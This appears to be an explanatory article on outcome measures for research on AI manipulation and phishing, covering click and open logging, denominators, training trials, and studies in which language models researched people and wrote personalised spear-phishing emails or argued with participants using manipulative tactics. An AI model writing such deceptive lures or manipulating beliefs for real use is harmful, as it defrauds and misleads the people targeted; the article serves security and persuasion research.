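# Choosing outcome measures for AI manipulation studies, from opening a message to real harm

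## The stages from a message to a loss, and what studies count at each

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to give up information, money or access. A typical message imitates a bank, a courier or the recipient's own IT department and links to a fake login page. Spear phishing is tailored to one recipient. Security teams have long tried to measure how often such messages succeed. Language models have widened the question because they can write the emails and also argue with a person at length about a vote or an investment.

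Any study of AI manipulation needs an outcome measure, the event or score it counts as success or failure. Possible measures range from opening an email to losing money, and they can give figures that differ by a factor of ten within a single dataset.

### How the studies work

Much of the field evidence on phishing comes from simulated phishing, in which an organisation, or researchers working with one, sends people harmless imitations and logs what they do. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (Jayatilaka, Beu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine. A commercial platform such as KnowBe4 or Cofense sends a lure (a story meant to get a response), anyone who clicks is taken to a short training page, and those who clicked later get another lure to test whether the training had a lasting effect. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026)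 analyses such logs from a large research university, where faculty and staff received 17 campaigns between June 2016 and February 2020.

Small choices in a study's set-up determine what it can count. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) tested a company's employees without telling them they were in a study. Three simulated emails led to a site with a login form, and the company logged clicks and submitted credentials separately, but only a submission counted as a failure. Nobody stored what people typed, so an invented password counted the same as a real one. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which covers more than 13,000 simulated emails over 12 months, counts clicks, downloads and submissions of personal information together as unsafe behaviour. An employee who clicked, saw a login form and closed the tab would therefore pass in the first study but fail in the second.

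In experiments on AI persuasion, by contrast, participants rate a belief, talk to a model about it, and rate the belief again. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies this way with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Most then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side, while a control group read information cards that also leaned one way. Everyone then rated the belief again and faced two tasks with some real consequence, one asking for a commitment in principle and one for money.

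A changed rating is an early event, roughly comparable to a click. The person has not yet acted on the new belief, and no one has been hurt as a result. Akbulut and colleagues stop short of serious harm partly because it would be unethical to inflict it on participants.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion experiments also raise a problem of definition that phishing studies mostly avoid. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that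 plants a false belief, but manipulation can also work without falsehood, for instance by playing on someone's emotions to get them to do something.

Phishing is deceptive by definition, so researchers studying it can concentrate on counting results. But a belief rating can move ten points whether the model offered good evidence or frightened the participant. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and count the model's manipulative tactics separately. They treat manipulation as a harm in its own right, because it undermines a person's reasoning even when it fails. For the outcome to be harmful too, the attempt has to change a belief or behaviour, and the change has to be bad for the person. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the line between honest and manipulative persuasion is blurry in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven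 health benefits while shaming the client's body.

### The chain and its formula

A phishing email usually has to clear several stages before it costs anyone money. It gets past the filter and reaches an inbox. The recipient opens it, clicks the link and discloses something, often a password. The attacker misuses what they have obtained, say by logging in and redirecting a payment, and somebody bears the loss. The share of people or messages at one stage that go on to the next is the conversion at that stage. Put together:

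**expected loss = messages sent × the conversion at each stage × average loss per victim**

Each conversion rate is the chance of reaching one stage given the stage before it, such as the chance that someone opens a delivered message or clicks after opening it. Multiplying these rates is valid only if they all describe the same kind of message sent to the same kind of people.

*Spear phishing* (2014), an article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, gives a worked example of a mass campaign. Attackers send 1,000,000 messages and filters block 99%, which leaves 10,000. Recipients open 3% of those (300) and click in 5% of the opened ones (15). Half of the clicks produce a victim, which gives 7.5, rounded to 8. At $2,000 per victim, the attackers take in $16,000. The victims' losses may well be larger once they have paid for the clean-up.

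If one conversion rate halves and the others stay the same, the expected loss also halves. But a change in one rate may change the others. For example, a lure that doubles clicks by making people curious could attract visitors who leave as soon as the page asks for a password, so the expected loss would barely change. Whether a study can use an early measure in place of a late one depends on whether the conversion rates between them stay the same.

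Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, simulated how differences between users affect a whole system's risk. The most vulnerable users accounted for a large share of the risk from both random phishing and spear phishing. An average conversion rate across all staff therefore suits a mailing sent to everyone, but it will be too low if the attacker can pick out the most vulnerable people.

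This chain is the usual route, but people can skip stages by replying to the email with the information, opening an attachment, or phoning the number at the bottom. Hydari and colleagues summarise an older experiment by Wright and Marett in which 299 business students each received a secret code for a course website, and later an email from a made-up database administrator asking them to reply with it. The deception worked on 32% of the students, but counting clicks would have missed all of them.

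Other attacks don't use email. The telecoms company Verizon (2026) found that simulated attacks by voice and text had a median click rate 40% higher than simulated emails. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement from a vendor that supplied some of the data, gives the medians as 2% for voice and text and 1.4% for email. An organisation that tests only email has no conversion figure for voice and text to put into the formula.

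A report to the security team can interrupt the chain. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) models the chance of a report as the chance that the email reaches the user, times the chance that the user detects it, times the chance that a user who has detected it notifies someone. In the model, users click only when they fail to detect the attack. In practice, some people click first and report afterwards. Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018), in *Phishing in an Academic Community*, saw this when they sent fake prize emails to students at their own university in Maryland. Many students who had been fooled reported the email, and within hours the student events board had posted warnings across campus. By then most of the victims had already clicked, often within minutes of the email's arrival.

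Reports also complicate the formula because recipients do not fail independently. One person's report can lower the conversion rate for everyone who has not yet opened the message.

### One university, four rates

The logs that Hydari and colleagues studied contain 192,840 simulated messages to 19,341 employees, about ten each. The unit is one delivered message to one employee, so the filter stage, which removed 99% of the mail in the worked example above, does not appear at all. Four measures come out of these logs:

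| What the platform recorded | Rate | Which messages it covers | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 35.15% | Those with open tracking switched on | Staff open more than one phishing email in three |
| Click | 12.47% | All campaigns | Staff click on one phishing email in eight |
| Credential entry | 2.99% | Those where the measure applied | Staff hand over credentials 3% of the time |
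| Report | 5.62% | All campaigns | Staff report only one phishing email in eighteen |

Every headline is accurate, apart from any errors in how the platform records opens and clicks. A vendor selling training would presumably pick the open rate, which is nearly twelve times the 2.99% that a security manager defending last year's budget would pick. Opening an email is hardly a failure, since an employee may need to read it to see that it is fake.

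The report rate does not belong on the same scale as the other rates, because a person can both click and report the same message. Each message ends in one of four states: click and report, click only, report only, or neither. Hydari and colleagues count only "report without a click" as safe handling. The 5.62% report rate is therefore not the share of messages that staff handled well, and the remaining 94% includes many that people ignored.

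The table doesn't give a reliable figure for the share of clickers who go on to give up their credentials, which the formula needs. Dividing 2.99 by 12.47 gives 24%, but the click rate covers all 17 campaigns, while the researchers had data on opens and credential entry for only some of them and computed those rates over the messages that had data. The campaigns ranged from fake order confirmations to threats of account deletion, and there is no reason to expect the ones with credential data to have had an average click rate. If their click rate was 6%, about half of the clickers gave up credentials, but if it was 25%, only 12% did.

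The table's note also doesn't make clear whether an employee who never clicked counts as "no credentials entered" or as missing. If non-clickers were counted as missing, 2.99% would already be the share of clickers who typed something in, and dividing it again would make no sense. The open rate has the same problem, so dividing 12.47 by 35.15 does not give the share of openers who click. A real conversion rate has to come from the campaigns that recorded both stages, counting the same messages at each.

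### Denominators

A rate is a count divided by the size of a group (the denominator), and the choice of group can matter as much as the choice of event. In the 2014 example, the 15 clicks could be reported as a click rate of 5% of opened messages, 0.15% of delivered messages or 0.0015% of sent messages.

Diaz and colleagues sent emails to 1,350 students, and 741 clicked. That is 55% of those who were sent an email and 59% of those who opened one. Among the 482 students who answered a follow-up survey, 70% had clicked. The survey sample also changes which lure looks worse. A fake PayPal bill drew clicks from 45% of all its recipients and a fake notice from the IT department from 42%, but among survey respondents the figures were 46% and 75%. Students chose whether to answer the survey, and those who did were evidently not a representative sample of those who got the IT notice.

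The right denominator depends on the question. Expected loss is calculated from messages sent, so a rate per opened message is useful for estimating it only if the open rate is also reported. For testing something that people can see only inside the email, it is better to count only those who opened it. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) applies this reasoning to a security cue, a warning displayed with suspicious mail, because participants who never checked their inbox had no chance to see it. The same reasoning would not apply to testing a new subject line, because the subject line affects who opens the email, and the openers in the two groups would be different sorts of people.

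Studies also differ in whether they count people or messages. Jayatilaka and colleagues define the click rate as the percentage of employees who clicked, whereas the university's 12.47% is a percentage of messages. If every message had the same independent 12.47% chance of a click, about 74% of employees who received ten messages would click at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because some employees are more likely to click than others. Those who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. It would therefore be badly wrong to say that one in eight employees ever click, and the message rate alone is not enough to work out the right number. Some studies also count repeat clicks by the same person. *Improvement Of Email Threats Detection By User Training* (2017) uses a "global click response" that combines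 the share of people who clicked with the number of clicks per clicker, so a few people who click repeatedly can raise it.

### Comparison groups

Even a rate with the right denominator describes only what happened. To estimate the risk added by an AI-written lure or a persuasive chatbot, researchers also need to know what would have happened without it. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, 37.2% of the people who opened an email with the security cue clicked on the link, compared with 48.9% of those who opened one without it. The first figure alone can't show whether the cue helped. Together, they suggest that the cue may have prevented about a quarter of the clicks, but the two groups had only 86 and 94 openers, so the difference could be due to chance.

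The comparison also has to be between similar people. At the university, 20.04% of employees who clicked on one simulated email, and then saw the training page, clicked on the next, compared with 9.25% of those who hadn't clicked. Part of this gap of almost 11 percentage points arose because the employees who clicked the first time were already more susceptible. After adjusting for stable differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimated that the click itself raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

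A persuasion experiment measures an effect relative to its control group. In the Akbulut studies, the control group's cards were also one-sided, so the difference between the groups is the effect of talking to the model beyond that of reading slanted text. The same model would probably have looked more dangerous against a control group that read nothing. For phishing, the equivalent baseline is what the attacker would have sent without AI. If AI-written emails lead to credential entry in 3% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the old template, the added risk is half a percentage point, plus any risk from attackers being able to send more emails.

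## Opens and clicks: what the logs record and what they miss

People who run phishing simulations infer that someone opened an email or clicked a link when a request reaches a web server. Software also makes these requests on its own, sometimes often enough to ruin the count. Even when a person did cause the request, it is weak evidence of what that person believed.

### How a server records an open

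An email can contain images that stay on a server until a mail program requests them. OnVoard, a software vendor, explains that senders use this to count opens by putting a tiny image with a unique address into each recipient's copy. When the recipient's mail program loads the image, the sender's server receives the request, and the sender records an open for that recipient. Simulation platforms use the same method and usually call the image a "tracking pixel".

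The count is inaccurate because mail programs don't always fetch the image when someone opens the message, and they sometimes fetch it when no one has.

According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*, the Protect Mail Activity setting downloads remote content in the background "regardless of whether you engage with the email". A message can therefore count as opened even if its recipient deletes it unread. In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, the developer Cardwell disputes Apple's description after using the Mail app on two iPhones. He writes that Apple closed his bug report because it said the feature worked as expected. Two phones are not much evidence, but if he is right even some of the time, researchers can't correct open counts by assuming that every Apple mailbox downloads every image.

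Blocked images cause the opposite error. Apple's Mac version of the program lets people switch the setting off and block remote content until they choose to load it. Someone who does this can read the message and click the link without the server recording an open.

In an invented example, an organisation sends 1,000 messages, and 30% of recipients open theirs whatever mail settings they use.

| What the mail program does | Recipients | Real opens | Recorded opens |
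|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches images on arrival | 400 | 120 | 400 |
| Fetches images on opening | 400 | 120 | 120 |
| Blocks images | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 520 |

The recorded open rate is 52%, but the true rate is 30%. If nobody's email program fetched images on arrival and 600 people blocked images, the recorded rate would be 12%, even though people behaved the same way.

An error in the count of opens carries over to any rate that divides by opens. If 60 people click, they are 20% of the real openers, but the calculated rate is 11.5% with 520 recorded opens and 50% with the 120 recorded opens in the variant with more blocking.

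Comparing two randomly assigned groups helps only partly. If a better subject line raised real opens from 30% to 40%, the recorded rate in the table would go from 52% to 56%, because the change would show up only in the middle row. An experimenter would measure an increase of 4 percentage points when the true increase was 10.

Apple's feature can't have raised the 35% open rate in the university logs from the previous section, since those logs end in February 2020 and Apple launched it in 2021. Blocked images may have lowered that rate. An open rate from the same university today would be hard to compare with it.

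So a recorded open is evidence that the message reached a mailbox and may have appeared on someone's screen. For some purposes, other records are more reliable signs of exposure. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a large trial at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. Their data included whether each employee had logged in to Office 365, the email service, during each campaign, and they excluded anyone who never logged in during the study. A login doesn't show that the person saw the phishing email, but image settings can't create or hide a login record.

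### How a server records a click

Platforms log clicks much as they log opens. Living Security's *How to Identify and Address False Positives on the Phishing Tool* says that each simulated email contains a link with a unique token, a string of characters tied to one recipient. When a browser requests that link, the platform records a click for that recipient. If the recipient forwards the email and a colleague clicks the link, the platform still records the click under the original recipient.

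The main problem with click logs is that security products also follow links, to check where they lead before a person opens them. KnowBe4's *Identify and Address False Positives* counts any click that no user made as a false positive, and lists spam filters, add-on security packages and software on the user's device among the causes. Organisations can exempt simulated phishing from filtering, which vendors call whitelisting or allowlisting, but several products may inspect the same message and each needs its own exemption. GoldPhish's *Troubleshooting Guide* warns that automated scanning can push the recorded click rate as high as 100%.

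A click rate of 100% is obviously wrong, but a scanner that follows one link in fifty would be much harder to notice. It would add two percentage points to a rate that may not be much higher than 2% without it.

Platforms look for several signs of a machine:

- **Timing.** Jericho Security's *Classify click false positives* directs support staff to look for many clicks within seconds of delivery, and for several recipients with matching timestamps.
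- **Browser identity.** Browsers identify themselves when they request a page. Keepnet, another simulation vendor, reports a campaign in which it discarded clicks from HeadlessChrome, a version of the Chrome browser that runs without a screen.
- **Trap links.** Keepnet also uses honeypot links, which a human reader has no reason to follow. In one case these picked up repeated visits from a security tool's network address.
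- **Network address.** Ho and colleagues used this one, and describe it in enough detail for others to copy.

In two early months of the San Diego trial, someone had set up part of the exemption incorrectly, and Microsoft's software crawled the links in some campaigns. The researchers therefore deleted every click from Microsoft's networks. An employee's own click stayed in the data even if the crawler had also visited the link, and employees whose links only the crawler had visited counted as not having clicked. A different mistake led Office 365 to quarantine nearly all the simulated emails to one control cohort in month 3 and another in month 4, so the researchers dropped each cohort's data for the affected month. Including that data would have made the click rate among untrained employees misleadingly low.

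All these filters can let scanner clicks through and remove real ones. A timing rule will miss a scanner that waits ten minutes and imitates an ordinary browser, and it may exclude a person who taps a link the moment a notification appears. The San Diego rule would miss a scanner from any company other than Microsoft, and could in principle delete a real click by someone browsing through a Microsoft-hosted connection.

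Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, admit that automated clicks may have entered their data from a financial technology firm, and argue that their large sample reduces the problem. This doesn't hold for the click rate itself, because a large sample reduces only random error. If scanners follow 3% of links, they follow 3% in a sample of a million too.

Random assignment does more to help, as long as the scanners treat all groups alike. If scanners visit a share *s* of links and people would click on a share *p*, independently of each other, then

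**recorded click rate = s + (1 − s) × p**

If two groups have true click rates of 4% and 2%, and the scanner rate is 5% for both, the recorded rates are 8.8% and 6.9%. The gap barely changes, from 2 to 1.9 percentage points, but the relative reduction falls from 50% to 22%. A study that reported only the relative reduction would badly understate the effect of training. If the groups receive emails with different links or wording, filters may well scan one set more than the other, which would make the gap in percentage points unreliable too.

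### What a human click means

Even if the filtering works perfectly and a person really did click, the log doesn't show why. They may have believed the message, been curious about an odd email, or wanted to look at the page before deciding whether to report it. A report shortly after the click could come from someone who was cautious or from someone who was fooled and then realised.

Whether the distinction matters depends on the attack. In a drive-by download, the page tries to install malicious software as soon as it loads, usually by exploiting a flaw in the browser. The attacker needs nothing more from the visitor after the click, whatever the visitor believes, although an up-to-date browser may still stop the attack. In credential phishing, a visitor who looks at the fake login page and closes it has given away very little. Other attacks also require the visitor to act after the click.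 For example, "ClickFix" pages pose as a test that the visitor is human and ask them to paste a command into their own computer. In Verizon's data, these made up about 2.7% of the attacks blocked at the browser, far behind ordinary phishing pages and malicious downloads.

The San Diego trial counted any click on the embedded link as a failure, so all of its "failure rates" below are click rates. Its lures imitated drive-by downloads or credential phishing, and the hospital took the templates from a "Drive-By" library belonging to Proofpoint, whose platform it used. A click is a sensible definition of failure for a drive-by attack, but for credential phishing it includes people who might have stopped at the login page. The trial could not separate them because clicking led to a training page or an error message. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for passwords or downloaded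 attachments.

### The lure sets most of the rate

UC San Diego Health sent out simulated phishing on roughly one day a month between January and October 2023, in eight campaigns with ten different emails. After cleaning, the data covered 19,789 employees, whom the hospital had randomly assigned to five groups of about 3,950. Four groups saw some form of training page after a click, while the control group saw a "404" error page that didn't mention phishing. Within each group, the hospital also randomised people to one of four sequences of emails, so the researchers could compare trained and untrained employees on the same lure in the same month.

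Click rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about resetting an Outlook account to 30.8% for one about changes to the vacation policy. Similar themes didn't produce similar rates. An email about enrolling for benefits, which seems close in topic to the vacation message, had a click rate of 7.6%.

Training had a much smaller effect than the choice of lure. The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, while the gap between the weakest and strongest lures was 29 points, about seventeen times as large. A statistical model that adjusted for lure, month and earlier failures put the trained groups' odds of clicking 9.5% lower, a statistically significant difference.

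An organisation could therefore send the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, do nothing in between, and report that clicks had fallen from 31% to 2%. Ho and colleagues think this may explain why some earlier studies, which followed click rates over time with no control group, found large benefits from training.

The lure also changes how effective the training looks, even with a proper control group:

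| Lure | Control group | Four training groups, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account compromised | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| DocuSign document | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Even with a large randomised trial and honest reporting, a researcher who tested only the compromised-login lure would conclude that training prevents two thirds of clicks, while one who tested only the vacation lure would conclude that training does nothing.

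The 1.7 points need one more qualification. They are an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to training whether or not a person received it. Employees saw a training page only if they clicked, so those who hadn't yet clicked had received nothing. Those who did see it mostly ignored it: more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of them. (Some of the zero-second visits may come from browsers that block the script that timed them. A scanner that slipped past the network filter could leave the same trace.)

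People who had completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had received one but not completed it. The trial randomised which type of training people were offered but could not randomise who finished it, so the difference may arise because conscientious people both finish training and avoid phishing links. Ho and colleagues reply that people who finished the static version showed no such benefit, which self-selection alone would not predict. This is reasonable evidence against self-selection, but the interactive version required people to answer every question before they could finish, so it may have selected more strongly for conscientious people.

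This also applies to experiments with AI-written phishing. If the model writes about vacation policy and the human-written comparison is about a password reset, the experiment will mostly measure the effect of the story chosen.

### Rating how hard a lure is

If lures matter this much, a click rate needs some statement of how difficult the lure was. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale for this purpose. Raters judge an email on two things. The first is how many cues it contains, meaning visible flaws such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious link. The second is premise alignment, or how well the story fits the recipients' work and the email they normally get. Rozema and Davis set out the combinations like this:

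| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

A well-written message about this month's performance reviews, sent to people who are expecting one, would be hard to detect, unlike a clumsy message about a parcel nobody ordered.

Rozema and Davis used the scale in a trial with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm between December 2024 and April 2025. The firm randomly assigned staff to watch videos and take a quiz (6,023 people), to do the same and then practise on example emails (6,026), or to receive no training until the study was over (462). Each person then got one simulated phishing email, which the firm's security staff had rated as easy, medium or hard.

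Click rates rose with the difficulty rating, from 7.0% for easy lures to 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard. Training made no detectable difference to click rates. Those who only watched the videos clicked 10.6% of the time, those who also practised 10.4%, and the control group 9.8%. If training had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 45% of the time (p = 0.450). Training also had no significant effect on reports to the security team (p = 0.417).

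The control group is too small for this result to contradict San Diego's. It had 462 people and a click rate of 9.8%, which is about 45 clicks. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of training that runs from a reduction of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5. San Diego's reduction of 1.7 points is within that interval. The firm's trial rules out a large benefit, but its results are consistent with either a small benefit or none.

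The result may also have depended on the lure. Training seemed to increase clicks on easy emails and reduce them on hard ones. The video training's effect was 9.67 points better on hard lures than on easier ones. Rozema and Davis describe the overall interaction between training and difficulty as not statistically significant, although they report a p-value of 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern is also uncertain because splitting 462 control employees across three levels of difficulty leaves few clicks in each. In addition, the same vendor produced both the training and the test emails, so the training may have prepared people for that vendor's style. If the pattern is real, an organisation could make the same training look harmful or helpful by choosing easy or hard lures.

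Rozema and Davis overstate their results when they present them as the first large-scale validation of the Phish Scale, because their published ratings don't follow the scale's own table. An accounting email about American Express charges, a notice about a restricted mobile device and an invitation to a performance review all have 16 cues and strong alignment, but their labels are easy, medium and hard respectively. Two warnings about software vulnerabilities have 16 and 18 cues and weak alignment, which the table would make easy, but both are labelled hard. The raters may have had good reasons that the scores don't capture. In that case, the judgement of experienced security staff predicted the clicks, rather than the scores alone, and the study doesn't show that another organisation would get the same gradient by filling in the form.

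Rozema and Davis point out another problem with the scale. It relies on flaws such as poor grammar, which language models can avoid. Emails without such flaws would tend to fall in the top row of the table, where only alignment separates them and two of the three boxes are "hard". Researchers should still report the rating, but it will distinguish less between AI-written emails than it did between older ones.

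### From one message to many

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, with data from October 2024 to November 2025, is the broadest recent benchmark. The 1.4% median for simulated email mentioned earlier comes from 8,395 campaigns. The 2% figure for voice and text comes from only 35, and Verizon warns that this sample is small.

At San Diego the median lure drew clicks from about 9.4% of recipients, roughly seven times Verizon's median. The choice of templates could account for most of that gap, since the two San Diego emails about account problems had click rates of 1.8% and 1.9%, close to Verizon's median. The gap therefore doesn't show that hospital staff are that much easier to fool than other people. A median across campaigns also gives a test on fifty people the same weight as a test on fifty thousand, and some campaigns presumably had click rates far above it.

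Even a low rate per message adds up, as the earlier estimate for ten university emails showed. With the same independent chance *p* of a click on each of *n* messages, the chance of at least one click is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

At 10% per message, about 65% of people click at least once over ten messages.

In the San Diego trial, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% (11,077 of 19,789) had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth month. The hospital could truthfully have reported either that nine in ten employees had passed the first test or that most had failed at least one.

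The real figure is lower than the formula predicts. Weighting each lure's click rate by the number of people who received it gives an average of about 12.7% per message. If clicks were independent, 66% of people would click at least once across eight messages at that rate, or about 64% after allowing for employees who missed some of the campaigns. The shortfall suggests that clicks are concentrated among some people. The number of repeat clickers also suggests this, since 3.5% of employees clicked on at least four emails, compared with about 1% if clicks were independent, and one person clicked on all eight. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it overestimates how many people will click at least once and underestimates how many will click repeatedly.

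Clustering has limits, though, since hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and clicked on the eighth. Ho and colleagues conclude that studies with only one or a few emails per person very probably underestimate how much of a workforce is susceptible. At the financial technology firm, everyone received a single email, so the click rate of 10.4% is both the share of emails clicked and the share of people who clicked. It doesn't show how many of the other 89.6% would have clicked on a second or third email.

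When an attacker needs only one employee to click, the relevant *n* is the number of employees. At Verizon's median click rate of 1.4%, and assuming employees act independently, sending one email to each of 100 staff has a 76% chance of getting at least one click. With 1,000 staff, at least one click is almost certain. Halving the click rate to 0.7% would still leave that chance above 99.9% at the larger firm.

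## Click rates in studies of AI-written phishing

Published click rates for phishing emails written by language models range from under 5% to over 50%. In two of the most direct tests, models searched the web for information about each recipient and wrote a tailored email, and the researchers counted clicks on the link. The click rate was 54% in one test and 10% in the other. The tests used different models, but they also differed in who the recipients were, what the researchers had told them and what the emails offered.

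### The 54% experiment

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. A 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, adds detail. The team's tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for each target and write a profile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn the profile into an email. The link in each email led to a survey about the study, so the experiment had no login page and ended at the click.

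The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

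The journal version shows the intervals only as error bars, so the figures here are recalculations using the same method. (One passage swaps the sizes of the two AI groups, which makes almost no difference.)

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed on par with human experts. The two click rates are almost identical, but with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be roughly 26 percentage points in either direction. The AI emails clearly beat the control, with 4.7 times as many clicks, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain. One more click in the control group would have reduced the ratio to 3.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 7.

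The participants were also unusual. Heiding and colleagues recruited them with flyers around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, and offered a $5 gift card or charity donation. They asked people for their affiliation and field of work, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They didn't mention phishing or say they would record clicks. Because participants had agreed to receive targeted emails, they had a reason to click that an ordinary employee lacks. Their sign-up answers also helped the search tool find the right person, and a real attacker might have less information.

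Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true click rates could be even higher, because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, meaning that they claimed the $5 reward within a week or clicked the phishing link. All 44 people who clicked therefore count as active. Dividing 44 by 60 would give a click rate of 73%, but that would wrongly exclude anyone who read the email, ignored it and didn't claim the reward.

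### What the control email can show

Measuring the effect of AI authorship required a control email that was otherwise the same as the AI emails, but the one used was very different. It invited a "Dear Researcher" to an eight-week workshop costing $320, while the published examples from the expert and AI groups offered research opportunities and asked for no money. The workshop was due to start on 1 February 2024, but the deadlines in the other two examples were in mid-November 2024. If all the emails went out at about the same time, the control group was invited to a workshop that had started nine months earlier.

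The gap between 12% and 54% therefore combines the effects of who wrote the email, how much the sender knew about the recipient, what the email offered and whether its dates made sense. The San Diego results showed that the choice of lure alone can change a click rate by 29 points.

The expert group helps separate these effects. The "human experts" were the researchers themselves, who wrote one email for the whole group, inviting students from any field to apply for research assistant posts. This email did as well as those the AI had researched and written for each person. The groups are too small to prove much, but the result suggests that a relevant offer explains a lot of the gap, and that an attacker can get most of the benefit without AI or individual research.

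Personal details may still have helped. About 40% of the survey responses in the AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

Even the expert group's 54% click rate is uncertain, because a formatting error in 11 of its 24 emails turned the last 25 words into one long link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). Heiding and colleagues note that the error's apparent effect could be due to chance. The match between the experts' and the AI's click rates could also be due to chance.

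The experiment may also understate AI's advantage in getting past spam filters. During testing, mail systems blocked several spam messages being considered as controls, so the researchers dropped those and softened the wording until an email got through. No filter blocked an AI-written email. If a real attacker had sent the original spam, filters would have blocked some of it before anyone could click, so the AI emails might have a larger lead in clicks per message sent than per message delivered.

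### A larger test at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) targeted 7,741 staff addresses at TU Braunschweig. A web search found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For most of these people, a chain of fairly small open models condensed the top five search results into a profile, picked a suitable fake sender and wrote an email. The emails were mostly about academic matters, such as conference invitations and requests to collaborate. The process cost about three cents per person.

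The researchers compared these emails with two generic ones. GPT-4o wrote one, an invitation to a survey about communication at the university. The other was a conventional password-reset scam based on a template from the university's phishing training. A security researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
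| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The recipients in this study hadn't volunteered, but a week before the first phishing email, the university announced the exercise, sent links to training material and told staff to delete suspicious emails without clicking, even if they thought the emails were part of the exercise. Czybik and colleagues reasonably argue that this lowered the click rates. It may also have distorted the comparison between emails, because training would probably help people more against a password-reset scam, especially one modelled on earlier training emails, than against an invitation to a conference in their field.

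The university also whitelisted the sending server in its spam filter. This may not have mattered much, since the filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed them to the attack. As in Heiding's experiment, a click led straight to an explanation, with no fake login page. Neither paper describes checking for clicks by security scanners.

These conditions help explain the gap between 54% and 10%. Heiding's participants had signed up to receive emails and worked or studied in fields where a research opportunity was attractive. The Braunschweig group included administrators and technicians. Some of them may have been on holiday or no longer used the address, and all of them had instructions not to click.

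### Recalculating the near-tripling

Czybik and colleagues report as their main result that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. They describe their click rates as shares of delivered emails, which is correct for the generic emails. But the 10.0% for AI-personalised emails is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by the 3,177 delivered gives 10.4%.

This slip slightly understates the effect. The paper also gives the increase as 2.74 times, which appears to come from comparing all personalised emails, including the 100 written by hand, with all generic ones. Without the handwritten emails, the ratio per delivered email is 2.6.

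Who received which email matters much more. Everyone who got a personalised email had a public profile, because the AI needed one to write it. Most people who got a generic email had no public profile, so the two groups may differ in their jobs, their email habits or how often they check the account. To test for this, the researchers randomly chose 600 people with profiles to receive generic emails instead, 300 for each version.

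People with profiles clicked more often on the generic emails too. Of those whose email was delivered, 18 of 264 (6.8%) clicked on the AI-written survey invitation and 14 of 283 (4.9%) clicked on the password reset. Among people without profiles, the rates were 3.2% and 4.0%.

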